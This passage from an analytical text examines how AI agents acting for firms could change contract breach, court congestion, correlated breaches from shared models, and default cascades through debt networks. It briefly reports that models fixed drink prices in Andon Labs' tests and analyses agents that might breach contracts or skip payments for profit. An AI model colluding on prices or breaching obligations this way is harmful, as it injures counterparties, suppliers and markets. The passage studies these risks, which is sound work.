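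Bond and Rai's real cases are anecdotal. At Childreach, a programme in Ecuador, defaults multiplied as word spread that few people were paying, that community leaders were stealing repayments and that Childreach was doing little about it. In a programme in Burkina Faso, a whole local sector tended to collapse after its first group of borrowers defaulted. A scandal or a bad harvest could produce the same pattern without any borrower calculating what the others would do.

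Borrower runs matter for contracts in general because they weaken the threat of lost future business, which deters breach without courts. A seller has much less to lose by cheating a regular customer if so many others are doing the same that the customer may go out of business.

### Slow courts and unpaid loans in Italy

The best evidence that slow courts change repayment comes from Italy, where the law is formally the same nationwide but the speed of the courts varies. In 2007, proceedings to seize a debtor's property took less than a year in Crema, in the north, and nearly seven years in Cosenza, in the south. Schiantarelli, Stacchini and Strahan (2019) used these differences in *Bank Quality, Judicial Efficiency and Loan Repayment Delays in Italy*.

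The researchers examined about 2.6 million quarterly records of loans to industrial firms between late 2008 and late 2013. The firms borrowed from about five banks each on average, so the researchers could compare how one firm treated different banks in the same quarter and rule out the simplest explanation for late payment, that the firm was short of money. In about 7% of the sample, firms were late in paying some banks but not others.

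Firms tended to delay payment to banks that had already lost a lot of money on bad loans. In the quarter of the country with the slowest courts, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) in a bank's past bad loans raised late payment by about 50% relative to the average. The same increase had no significant effect where courts were quick. Even the safest firms, including those with ample cash, held back payments to weak banks in areas with slow courts.

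A slow court therefore led to this selective delay only when firms also doubted that the bank would be worth borrowing from in future. This suggests that overloaded courts would harm trade between strangers more than trade between partners who expect to keep dealing with each other. An agent that buys from whichever supplier is cheapest that day has few such partners.

Schiantarelli and colleagues measured the courts' speed before the crisis, so that a flood of defaults could not be the cause of the delays. Their study therefore supports only half of the tipping-point argument, that slow courts encourage non-payment. On the other half, that a flood of defaults slows the courts, Drozd and Serrano-Padial point out that pending cases piled up in the United States, Italy and Spain after the 2007 financial crisis and made enforcement less effective. They also cite an estimate that a nine-month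 delay in foreclosure was associated with a 40% higher default rate among American homeowners who owed more than their homes were worth. None of this shows a whole legal system moving from performance to breach. Recession caused many of the defaults, and most borrowers went on paying.

*Vulnerability of Microfinance to Strategic Default and Covariate Shocks* describes a change in the opposite direction at a Pakistani lender, which suffered frequent defaults until early 2005. The lender then began to punish late payment strictly, and defaults fell almost to zero. This is consistent with a move from one stable outcome to another, but stricter punishment would also reduce defaults if there were only one stable outcome.

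### The rise in AI-assisted lawsuits

AI is already affecting how many claims reach the courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used official records of American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. People without lawyers brought or defended about 11% of these cases for nearly two decades, but the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490 in 2025, and almost all of the increase came from people bringing claims rather than defending them.

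Both the timing of the increase and the kinds of case involved fit the spread of AI. The growth was in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts. Areas that need sustained expertise, such as patents, hardly changed. A detector found AI-written text in 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, because everyone gained access to the models at once, leaving no comparison group without access.

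The courts have not slowed down so far. Cases without lawyers were about as likely to end within 180 days as they had been before the pandemic. But if courts keep receiving 79% more of these cases and each takes as long as before, the number open at any time must eventually rise by about 79% too. Each case also involves more work. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases averaged 23.3 filings, orders and other entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI, and the total per court had risen 158%. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships, and it has added few for decades.

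Most of these are not claims for breach of contract. A federal court can usually hear an ordinary contract dispute only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, so the machine-part buyer would have to sue in state court. State and local courts handle over 90% of American civil cases, and Shah and Levy expect the effect there to be larger because filing is cheaper and simpler.

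Evidence from state courts is less precise. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. However, one detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimate against filings that cited invented cases, which almost certainly came from AI.

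### When claims become cheap

If suing becomes cheaper, more victims should sue, which makes breach more expensive as long as the courts have room. In the court example, every victim sued. If only one in ten did, a seller who breached would expect to pay at most $500, so breach would always be profitable, even though the courts would never be full. If AI raised the share who sue to a half, the expected payment would be $2,500 when breaches were few, so no seller would gain by breaching if all the others performed.

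But the tipping point would still be 500 breaches. At that level 250 victims would sue and the courts would hear 100 of their cases, so a seller who breached would have the same 20% chance of paying as when every victim sued. Cheaper claims can keep sellers honest when most already are, but once the courts are full, only more court capacity raises the expected payment.

A campaign in Austria shows how much people can achieve with cheap legal claims without going to court. A German court had ruled that websites broke European data-protection law if they loaded fonts from Google's servers in a particular way. An Austrian lawyer then used automated tools to find such websites and wrote to their operators, threatening to sue. The lawyer asked for €100 in damages and €90 in costs, according to EFDPO's *Information event about Google Fonts in Austria* (2022).

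Merane and Stremitzer (2025) measured the effect in *Automated Private Enforcement* by following 1,517,429 websites in 32 European countries over two years. Within three months, the share of Austrian websites breaking the rule fell by 22.7 percentage points relative to the trend elsewhere, a reduction of nearly half. Max Planck Law's summary of the study adds that the campaign deterred other operators as well as those who received a letter. Few people would have sued over a font, so this is good evidence that automation can enforce duties that could previously be breached with almost no legal risk.

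Breach of contract would often be harder to police than the font violations. The lawyer's software could detect each violation from outside, and an operator could fix it by changing how the site loaded its fonts. But a seller that stops withholding refunds has to give up money. The campaign's success also doesn't show that its claims were valid. EFDPO noted that the law requires proof of the conditions for damages in each case and that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet tested whether the claims in the letters met this requirement.

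Weak claims can seriously damage a court system that is nearly full. Suppose 400 people in the court example file unfounded claims, and the courts can't tell them from real ones without a hearing. If 100 sellers breach, there are 500 claims for 100 places and the expected payment falls to $1,000, so the tipping point drops from 500 breaches to 100. With 500 unfounded claims, even a seller who breached alone would profit, so universal performance would no longer be stable.

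Unfounded claims also impose legal costs on sellers whether or not they have breached, so those costs don't encourage sellers to perform. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, according to a count by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. Not all of those employers will have broken the law. Shah and Levy found little change in how cases without lawyers ended, which suggests that the additional claims are about as strong as the earlier ones.

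Judges can restrict litigants who file excessively. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Florida appeal court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing his own papers in his case after he allegedly flooded a trial court with them, many written by AI. Such orders work against one prolific litigant, but they can't do much about thousands of people who each file a single weak claim.

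### The demand letter loses its value

Most disputes end without a hearing, often after a letter from a lawyer. Hoffman argues that such letters worked because they cost money, which showed that the sender was probably prepared to go further. A chatbot can now write a customer a well-drafted letter for free, so firms will learn less from receiving one. They will look instead for steps that are harder to fake, such as a complaint to a regulator, a lawyer's appearance in the case or a visit to a small claims court.

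Suppose a firm withholds refunds from 1,000 customers, of whom 100 would sue. When letters threatening to sue are expensive, those 100 send one and 25 others bluff. Four out of five letters are serious, so the firm pays all 125 customers and nobody goes to court. When letters are free, all 1,000 customers send one. Only a tenth of the letters are serious, so the firm ignores them all. The 100 customers who would sue now have to file claims, and the 25 who would have been paid for bluffing get nothing.

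The Austrian letters worked even though they took little effort to produce, probably because complying was such a small burden that recipients didn't need to judge how serious the sender was. A large firm that receives such letters every day has more at stake and more experience. Hoffman gives the example of a New York tenant whose landlord raised the rent after complaints about broken laundry machines. The tenant's ChatGPT letter got the machines fixed, which Hoffman attributes partly to the landlord knowing that the tenant might really complain to the state housing agency. If the agency had more complaints than it could handle, the same letter would be much less likely to work.

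Hoffman therefore wants governments to fund regulators, make small claims courts simpler to use and standardise complaint forms. A standard form would let an agency add up thousands of AI-written complaints and see which firms appear repeatedly. One investigation could then replace many separate hearings, much as a class action can.

### Adding capacity

Online courts save travel and hearing time. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decides small claims of up to C$5,000 largely online. A computer can do most of the work on undisputed claims, but a person still has to decide contested ones, and an agent that can write a plausible defence in seconds may contest nearly every claim.

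Arbitration can grow with demand because the parties pay for it. It worked well among the cotton merchants, whose trade associations could expel anyone who ignored an award. Elsewhere, a winner whose opponent refuses to pay must ask a court to enforce the award, which adds to the court's caseload. Clauses that make customers arbitrate one at a time can turn a single class action into thousands of separate cases.

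Automated adjudication could remove the limit on hearings, and it wouldn't have to be very accurate to deter breach. Suppose a program decides every claim, errs 10% of the time in each direction, and every buyer sues whether or not the seller delivered. A seller that breaches pays $4,500 on average, and one that performs pays $500. Breach therefore costs the seller $4,000 more and gains it only $1,000, so sellers would perform, as they would at any error rate below 40%.

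This holds only if sellers can't predict the errors, as they could if the program always rejected a certain kind of evidence. Appeals to human judges would correct some errors but bring back the capacity limit. If losing sides appealed a tenth of 1,000 decisions, the appeals would fill all 100 places in the court example. A faster decision also doesn't ensure that the winner gets paid. The Italian delays that Schiantarelli and colleagues measured were in seizing property, which takes officials and buyers as well as a ruling.

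Courts could also deter more breach with their existing capacity by announcing the order in which they will hear claims. Suppose courts can hear only 100 claims, each contract gets a number from 1 to 1,000 when the parties sign it, and courts always take the lowest numbers first. Sellers 1 to 100 know that a court would reach them, so they perform. Sellers 101 to 200 can infer that nobody ahead of them will use up the courts' time, so they perform too, and the same reasoning extends to seller 1,000. Universal breach is then no longer stable. Drozd and Serrano-Padial note that dividing up enforcement can break the link between borrowers' decisions, but they exclude it from their model because anti-discrimination law forbids lenders to select people by name or address. Random contract numbers might avoid that objection. Each seller would still have to trust those ahead of it to reason correctly,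 and a flood of unfounded claims against low numbers would defeat the scheme.

If these systems worked well, they could create the opposite problem. Max Planck Law warns that rarely enforced rules may become over-enforced once sending a legal threat costs almost nothing. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (Lawfare, 2026) lists "perfect enforcement" among the risks participants discussed. Many commercial contracts contain deadlines and specifications that both sides treat loosely. If a buyer's agent claimed damages for every delivery that was an hour late, it would be enforcing the contract as written, and suppliers would have to charge for punctuality that few buyers wanted.

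## Many agents breaching at the same time

A court system that can handle an average year's breaches can still be overwhelmed if most of them happen in the same week. Breaches by people tend to be spread out, because sellers have different reasons for breaching and notice opportunities at different times. AI agents may be more likely to breach at the same time because they share a model, a rule or a signal, which is called correlated breach.

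In a correlated breach, agents reach the same decision from the same facts, without needing any contact with each other. This differs from collusion, in which parties coordinate, as the models did when they fixed drink prices in Andon Labs' tests. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England committee that watches for risks to the financial system, has warned that trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Correlated breach also differs from contagion, in which one breach causes the next, as when an unpaid supplier can't pay its own suppliers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that influence each other from agents that fail alike because of the system's design. Stopping agents from communicating might prevent collusion, but it wouldn't prevent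 correlated breach.

### The same average with a different risk

Suppose 1,000 agents hold one contract each, and each has a 5% chance of breaching in any month. If they decide independently, about 50 breach each month, give or take 7. Now suppose they all follow the same rule and respond to the same signal, which triggers a breach in 5% of months. Then all 1,000 breach in those months and none in the rest. The average is 50 breaches a month in both cases.

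If the courts in the earlier example could hear 100 claims a month, they would hear every claim against the independent agents but only one in ten against the identical ones. Breaching would then be profitable for the identical agents, but only because they all did it at once.

Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between two agents' decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. For *N* agents that each breach with probability *p*, the variance of the number of breaches (the square of its standard deviation) is

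*N* *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 agents, even a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large as with independent agents.

The variance alone doesn't show what a bad month looks like, so suppose each agent sometimes follows the shared signal and otherwise decides on its own, with the same 5% chance of breach either way. If each agent follows the signal half the time, ρ is 0.5² = 0.25.

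| Correlation ρ | How often an agent follows the signal | Breaches in an ordinary month | Breaches when the signal triggers (5% of months) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 50 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 45 | 145 | 23 |
| 0.09 | 30% | 35 | 335 | 66 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25 | 525 | 109 |
| 1 | always | 0 | 1,000 | 218 |

At a correlation of 0.25, breaches exceed the tipping point of 500 in the court example in one month out of 20. Even at a correlation of 0.09, a bad month brings more than three times as many breaches as the courts can hear.

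Similar correlations can come from less dangerous patterns. If ten unrelated rules each governed 100 agents, ρ would be about 0.1, but 500 breaches would require at least five rules to trigger in the same month, which would happen about once in 16,000 months. A few models could therefore provide a lot of protection if they really were independent.

Correlation also makes a second supplier, a buyer's usual precaution, less useful. If two suppliers each fail 5% of the time, both fail 0.25% of the time if their failures are independent, about 1.4% if the correlation is 0.25, and 5% if it is 1. Each breach does more harm when many happen together. The machine-part buyer lost only $1,000 because it could get a similar part elsewhere for $11,000, but it would have lost the full $3,000 if the other sellers had breached too.

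### What agents might share

Many agents will run on the same few models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 and that three providers took 88% of business spending on models. Agents that run on different models may still have been trained on overlapping data with similar methods, and they may rely on the same legal-prediction tool. If that tool underestimated how often a certain kind of buyer sues, its subscribers would all start breaching contracts with those buyers.

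A change in the law can lead otherwise unrelated agents to breach at the same time. Suppose a state's highest court rules that buyers can't recover a common kind of lost profit, which cuts the award in the machine-part case from $3,000 to $2,000. Every seller with an outside bid between $12,000 and $13,000 now gains by breaching. Human sellers would hear of the ruling over several months, from lawyers or the trade press, and some never would. Agents could all redo their calculations the same afternoon. None of them would have made a mistake, so better legal predictions would only make their responses more uniform.

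Shared price data can have the same effect when the legal price of a breach is low. If many firms had agreed to sell at $10,000, expected to pay only $900 for a breach and followed the same price feed, they would all start breaching once the price passed $10,900. Full and certain damages would usually prevent this, because the award would rise with the market price.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

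Much of the research on this problem starts from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. In the paper's model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, one after the other in random order. Each can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm and the first firm hires its top choice, the second gets the runner-up on the same list, without the benefit of a separate evaluation. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

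Firms that buy legal predictions are similarly tempted to use the same predictor, because each wants the most accurate forecast and none bears all the harm that results when they make the same errors. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare is lost in a hiring market when firms share advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. That result may not apply to mass breach, because courts can handle only so many cases at once and a hiring market has no similar limit.

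Agents that run on different models may still not act independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

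Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Polling several models before breaching would therefore give a firm limited protection against a misreading of the law that the models shared.

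Forecasts of events show similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on questions with two possible answers and found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Copies of one model tended to be right or wrong together, much like agents that follow one signal.

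Begin and colleagues also convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent agents, *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]. At a correlation of 0.70, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more agents barely raises this number, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ.

If decisions to breach had a correlation of 0.40, the signal in the earlier example would trigger about 650 breaches at once. But these studies measured wrong answers, and models that miss the same trick question may still disagree about whether to keep a contract. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that whether models agree excessively depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

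*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured actions instead of answers. Seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest. More capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, unlike in the study by Kim and colleagues.

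Ross and colleagues also simulated a market and found that correlated behaviour can help as well as harm. With accurate information, adding AI traders brought prices closer to true values. When every agent read the same commentary falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors grew as AI traders took over the market, reaching five to seven times the baseline. The same should hold for breach. Agents that all correctly notice a better use for some goods could make many efficient breaches at once, while agents that all believe a false report about a court ruling could make many wasteful ones.

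### Countrywide's borrowers

People also breach at the same time when the payoff changes for all of them. In 2008 American states sued Countrywide, a large mortgage company, for deceptive lending. In a settlement announced on 6 October, it agreed to offer easier terms to subprime borrowers, who generally have weak credit records. Some could get an interest rate as low as 3.5%. Most borrowers had to be at least 60 days behind to qualify, so someone who was up to date could become eligible by missing two payments. Newspapers reported the terms almost two months before the programme was due to start.

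Mayer, Morrison and colleagues (2014), in *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior*, compared Countrywide's borrowers with similar borrowers at other companies. Immediately after the settlement was announced, Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by about 0.54 percentage points, a relative increase of 10%. A 2011 version of the paper put the overall increase at 13%. It was more than 20% among borrowers who could have charged at least five months of mortgage payments to their credit cards, and who were therefore among the least likely to default otherwise. Late credit card payments did not increase, and neither did defaults on a group of Countrywide mortgages that the settlement didn't cover. A few borrowers wrote online that they had skipped payments to qualify.

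The borrowers didn't need to coordinate, because one public announcement had given them all the same reason to default. Still, it led to only five or six extra delinquencies a month for every 1,000 borrowers. Other borrowers may not have heard of the offer, or may have worried about their credit records or thought it wrong to stop paying. An agent that managed a household's debts could have read the settlement the day it came out. If its only goal was to save money, it might have recommended missing two payments whenever the likely saving outweighed the damage to the borrower's credit record.

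The response among agents could therefore be much larger, but the study can't show by how much. Countrywide had also reserved the right to screen borrowers more strictly if it detected many deliberate defaults, so a mass response might have ended the easy terms.

### Why agents might still act differently

Different models can give opposite advice. If half of all firms used the model that recommended breach 3.9% of the time in Rizner and Krzus's study, and half used the one that recommended it 100% of the time, about 52% would be advised to breach. If they followed that advice, a very large number of firms would still breach at the same time. Rizner recommends checking important advice across several systems, which would help a firm notice that its usual model was an outlier. But if many firms consulted the same set of models and followed the majority, they would act more alike than if each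 had relied on a different model.

Firms also give their agents different goals and instructions. In ContractSim, adding a few sentences to the instructions greatly reduced breach, so two firms' agents could behave quite differently even if they ran on the same model. Begin and colleagues lowered the correlation between copies of one model from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving each a different role, such as sceptic or domain expert, but this only raised the effective number of independent agents from about 1.6 to 2.

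Differences in the firms' circumstances could matter more. Suppose 1,000 sellers of machine parts have outside bids spread evenly from $4,000 to $14,000. With damages of $3,000, the 100 sellers with bids above $13,000 breach. If a ruling cuts damages to $2,000, another 100 breach, and the other 800 still perform even if they all use the same model and make the same calculation. But if every seller had a bid of $12,500, all 1,000 would breach on the day of the ruling. Sellers are therefore less likely to breach at the same time on custom goods than on duties that look the same to everyone, such as paying a small refund.

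### Warnings from financial authorities

Financial authorities have discussed similar agents mainly in the context of trading and bank deposits. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, but that herding could become one, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank was planning to test for herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

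In June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned in *Agents of change* that agents could amplify market stress if they responded similarly to the same triggers. The Bank and its partners are using simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide limits or halts on trading if faulty models caused a collapse. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that common technologies and providers are deepening connections across the financial system.

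The advocacy group Better Markets describes a scenario in which companies' agents all detect the same risk at a bank and withdraw the companies' money within seconds. This would not be a breach of contract, because depositors have a right to withdraw their money. But agents that can move deposits that fast could also stop paying suppliers within seconds.

So far, few financial firms give agents that much freedom. In a survey that the Bank and another regulator published in October 2026, 46% of respondents used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank's committee thinks firms still make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions.

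Similar models may also be less of a problem than similar rules. Kohli simulated AI wealth advisers and calculated that, at current market shares, the views of clients' agents are about as diverse as those of two independent investors, however many agents there are. These shared views mostly moved money from one asset to another. Market-wide selling came instead from automatic rules, such as cutting risk when prices became volatile, and from agents that traded more after large price moves. Varying the rules, spreading trades over time and limiting agents' share of trading together reduced extreme sell-offs by 63%, while using more model providers made almost no difference.

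Kohli's agents were equations, so the percentages may not carry over to real agents. But the reasoning applies to breach policies too. If firms using ten different AI models all told their agents to stop deliveries once the market price was 10% above the contract price, the agents would still breach at the same time.

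## How one default spreads to other contracts

In a default cascade, one party's failure to pay or deliver causes others to default. A firm that always keeps its contracts when it can may still fail to pay because one of its customers didn't. Breach can therefore spread without any shared model, rule or signal. Damages protect poorly against cascades because courts award them to the other party to the broken contract, while much of the loss may fall on people further along the chain.

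### One withheld payment

Suppose A owes B $100, B owes C $100 and C owes D $100, all due on the same day. B and C each hold $20 in cash and cannot borrow. A has the money, but its agent doesn't pay because B is unlikely to sue over $100.

| Debt | Amount due | Amount paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| B to C | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| C to D | $100 | $40 | $60 |

C can pay $40 because it has its own $20 and the $20 from B. The shortfalls come to $240, although A withheld only $100.

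The $240 overstates the loss because it counts the same missing money at each step. B and C have each lost $20 in cash and D is $60 short, which adds up to the $100 that A kept. If A paid B a month later with interest, B could send C the missing $80, C could send D the missing $60, and everyone would be roughly where they should have been, except for any harm from the delay that the late payments could not undo.

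Suppose C puts B into bankruptcy, and B closes a business that would have earned its owners another $200. When A finally pays its $100, the money goes to B's estate. If the trustee's costs take $30 and a bank with a prior claim takes $50, C gets $20 of the $80 it is still owed. C generally can't sue A, because they have no contract, and B's estate probably couldn't recover the $200, because the law limits claims for remote losses. A would then have paid $100 plus interest for a breach that destroyed more than $200 of value.

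A missed delivery can also harm outsiders, even if the court fully compensates the buyer. In the machine-part example, the seller created $1,500 of value by selling to the $14,500 bidder. But suppose the buyer needed the part to fill an order, the delay costs the buyer's customer $4,000, and the customer's contract excuses the buyer from paying for delays. The breach then causes a net loss of $2,500. If the buyer had to compensate its customer, the $4,000 would be part of the buyer's loss, and the seller might have to cover it. Full compensation under one contract therefore protects outsiders only if the contracts that depend on it also provide full compensation.

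### The clearing model

In 2001, Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published a model for calculating who pays what in any network of debts, even if the debts run in a circle. *Strategic default in financial networks* (Allouch, Jalloul and Duncan, 2023) lists the model's three conditions. A firm pays its debts before its owners keep anything, it never pays more than it has, and if it can't pay in full, it pays every creditor the same fraction of what it owes them.

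Write *L*ᵢ for everything firm *i* owes, *e*ᵢ for the money it has from outside the network, and *α*ⱼᵢ for the share of firm *j*'s debts that it owes to firm *i*. Firm *i*'s total payment *p*ᵢ is then

*p*ᵢ = min{ *L*ᵢ , *e*ᵢ + Σⱼ *α*ⱼᵢ *p*ⱼ }.

Each firm pays what it owes or what it has, whichever is less, and what it has includes payments from its own debtors. Each payment can depend on all the others, so they have to be calculated together. One method is to assume that every firm pays in full, reduce the payments of firms that can't, and repeat that step until the payments stop changing. Under mild conditions there is only one solution.

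A has the money to pay. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) lists among the model's requirements that "banks repay as much as they can", so under the model A would pay and nobody would default. To study a deliberate breach, we have to treat A as though it had nothing. The equation then gives the figures in the table, so B pays min{100, 20 + 0} = $20 and C pays min{100, 20 + 20} = $40. These results hold only if B and C pay all they can. If their agents also treat debts as options, B might keep its $20 as well.

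### Holding back money that is there

A firm may also hold money back out of caution. *Liquidity Commitments and Strategic Settlement in Financial Networks* (El Kaissi, 2026) models banks that choose how much to pay now and how much to delay, while still owing the rest. A bank that misses incoming payments expects to need more cash soon, so it wants a larger reserve. It may therefore cut its own payments by more than a dollar for each dollar it doesn't receive. Suppose B and C each keep back an extra 10 cents for every dollar they fail to receive. B now pays $10 instead of $20, C pays $21 instead of $40, and the shortfalls rise from $240 to $269.

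Caution can do more damage when debts run in a circle. Suppose each of three firms owes the next $100 and has $20 in cash. Each wants a reserve of $10, plus 20 cents for every dollar it fails to receive. If they all pay, each firm receives as much as it pays out and keeps its $20, which is more than the $10 it wants in reserve. If nobody pays, each firm wants a reserve of $30 but has only $20, so it pays nothing. Either outcome can last, even though all three firms could pay in full and would be better off if they did.

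In El Kaissi's model, a bank holds back cash until the loss from delaying another dollar, which can include damage to its reputation, equals the expected loss from running short. It follows that where late payment has minor legal consequences and does little harm to a firm's reputation, firms will hold back more, and a freeze can start more easily.

Allouch and colleagues model firms that can choose whether to default. Each firm either saves towards its debts or spends the money now, depending on whether it expects its own debtors to pay. They prove that more than one stable outcome is possible only if the debts contain a cycle. The chain from A to D has no cycle, so B and C default because the money is missing, whatever they expect of each other.

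The cost of a rescue also depends on whether there is a cycle. In *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks*, Jackson and Pernoud (2020) find that a rescuer can recover all the money it spends to end a self-fulfilling cycle of defaults, but not the money it spends to stop other cascades. In the circle of three firms, a rescuer could lend one firm $100. Each firm would pay the next until the money returned to the first, which could then repay the loan. In the chain, a loan of $80 to B would protect C and D, but B couldn't repay it unless A paid.

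### Few partners or many

A firm can protect itself by spreading its business. If A had owed $20 to each of five firms like B, each could have covered the loss from its own cash. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that this protection works only up to a point.

An example with ten firms illustrates their model. Each firm owes the others $1,000 in total and is owed $1,000 by them. After wages and taxes, which it must pay first, each has $20 to spare, and none can raise money by selling assets. One firm then suffers an unexpected loss.

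| Pattern of debts | Firms that default after a $150 loss | Firms that default after a $250 loss |
|---|---|---|
| A ring, in which each firm owes only the next | 7 | 10 |
| Each firm owes all the others equally | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each | 5 | 5 |

After losing $150, the first firm uses its own $20 and is $130 short. In the ring, the second firm bears that whole shortfall, covers $20 of it and defaults on the other $110. The next five firms default in the same way, and the eighth absorbs the last $10. When each firm owes all the others, the first firm's nine creditors lose about $14 each, which each can cover with its own $20.

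A loss of $250 is more than the $200 that the ten firms together have to spare, so when it is spread among all of them, they now all fail, just as in the ring. With the separate groups, five firms survive because they have no dealings with the five that fail. But $150 of wages and taxes then goes unpaid, instead of $50.

If AI agents made it cheap to deal with many small suppliers and customers, commerce would probably become more densely connected. A single withheld payment would then do less harm. But if many initial defaults happened at once, as they might among agents that share a model or rule, the losses could exceed firms' spare cash and spread to firms that a sparser network would have protected. How well this applies to ordinary trade is uncertain, because Acemoglu and colleagues' main results assume that each firm owes as much as it is owed, while a manufacturer may owe its suppliers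 far less than its customers owe it.

### Unpaid suppliers in Sweden

Firms lend to each other by delivering goods before they are paid. According to *Deepening the Secondary Market* (Fleischman and Buchman, 2026), this trade credit typically amounts to around 20% of GDP in advanced economies, and American non-financial firms owe their suppliers about three times as much as they owe banks.

Jacobson and von Schedvin (2012), in *Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure*, studied what happened to Swedish suppliers when a customer went bankrupt between 1992 and 2010. About 9% of firms had a customer go bankrupt in a given year. This raised a supplier's own risk of bankruptcy by around 2 percentage points, roughly doubling the average annual risk. The risk rose by 43% when the unpaid claim was below 5% of the supplier's assets, by 133% when it was between 5% and 15%, and by 195%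 when it was larger. Suppliers with plenty of cash were less vulnerable, and those with heavy debts were more so.

The result barely changed when Jacobson and von Schedvin allowed for conditions in each industry, region and year, such as a local slump that could have ruined both customer and supplier. Losing the failed customer's future orders seems to explain only part of the effect, because the risk still rose by 48% when the customer was less than a tenth of the supplier's size.

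These figures imply that most cascades are short. If 9% of firms face an extra risk of 2 percentage points, customer failures account for about 0.18 points of an annual bankruptcy rate of 2%, or roughly one bankruptcy in eleven. Each failure therefore causes only about 0.1 further failures on average. Jacobson and von Schedvin still describe this as a significant part of all bankruptcies in the published 2015 version of their paper, and the 2012 version finds that the danger grows in recessions.

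The Swedish data also show why late damages may not help. Among suppliers that went bankrupt between 2007 and 2010 and had a customer fail around the same time, about 30% went bankrupt before the customer did. Jacobson and von Schedvin think the main reason is that customers often stop paying long before their own bankruptcy. They also cite research finding that ordinary suppliers usually recover nothing from a bankrupt Swedish customer, and on average only about 2% of what they are owed.

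The customers in this study were failing, but A could pay. A claim against a solvent firm is worth something, and B might be able to borrow against it. Deliberate non-payment should therefore ruin fewer suppliers than these figures suggest, unless the supplier needs the cash at once.

Firms can also spread a loss of cash without anyone going bankrupt. Amberg, Jacobson and colleagues found that Swedish firms that lost money to a cash-transport company's fraud took more credit from their suppliers and gave less to their customers. Jacobson and von Schedvin describe earlier research which found that firms pass late payment along until it reaches one that can borrow. In the chain, C could let B pay late and ask to pay D late in turn, and if D could get a bank loan, nobody would fail.

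Evidence from Italy is weaker. *Many-to-one contagion of economic growth rate across trade credit network of firms* (2015) used late payments handled by a large Italian bank in 2007 to test whether customers' growth affected their suppliers' growth, and found an effect only in some groups of firms. This doesn't contradict the Swedish results, which are about bankruptcy rather than slower growth, but it suggests that many firms absorb their customers' troubles.

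### Missing parts in America

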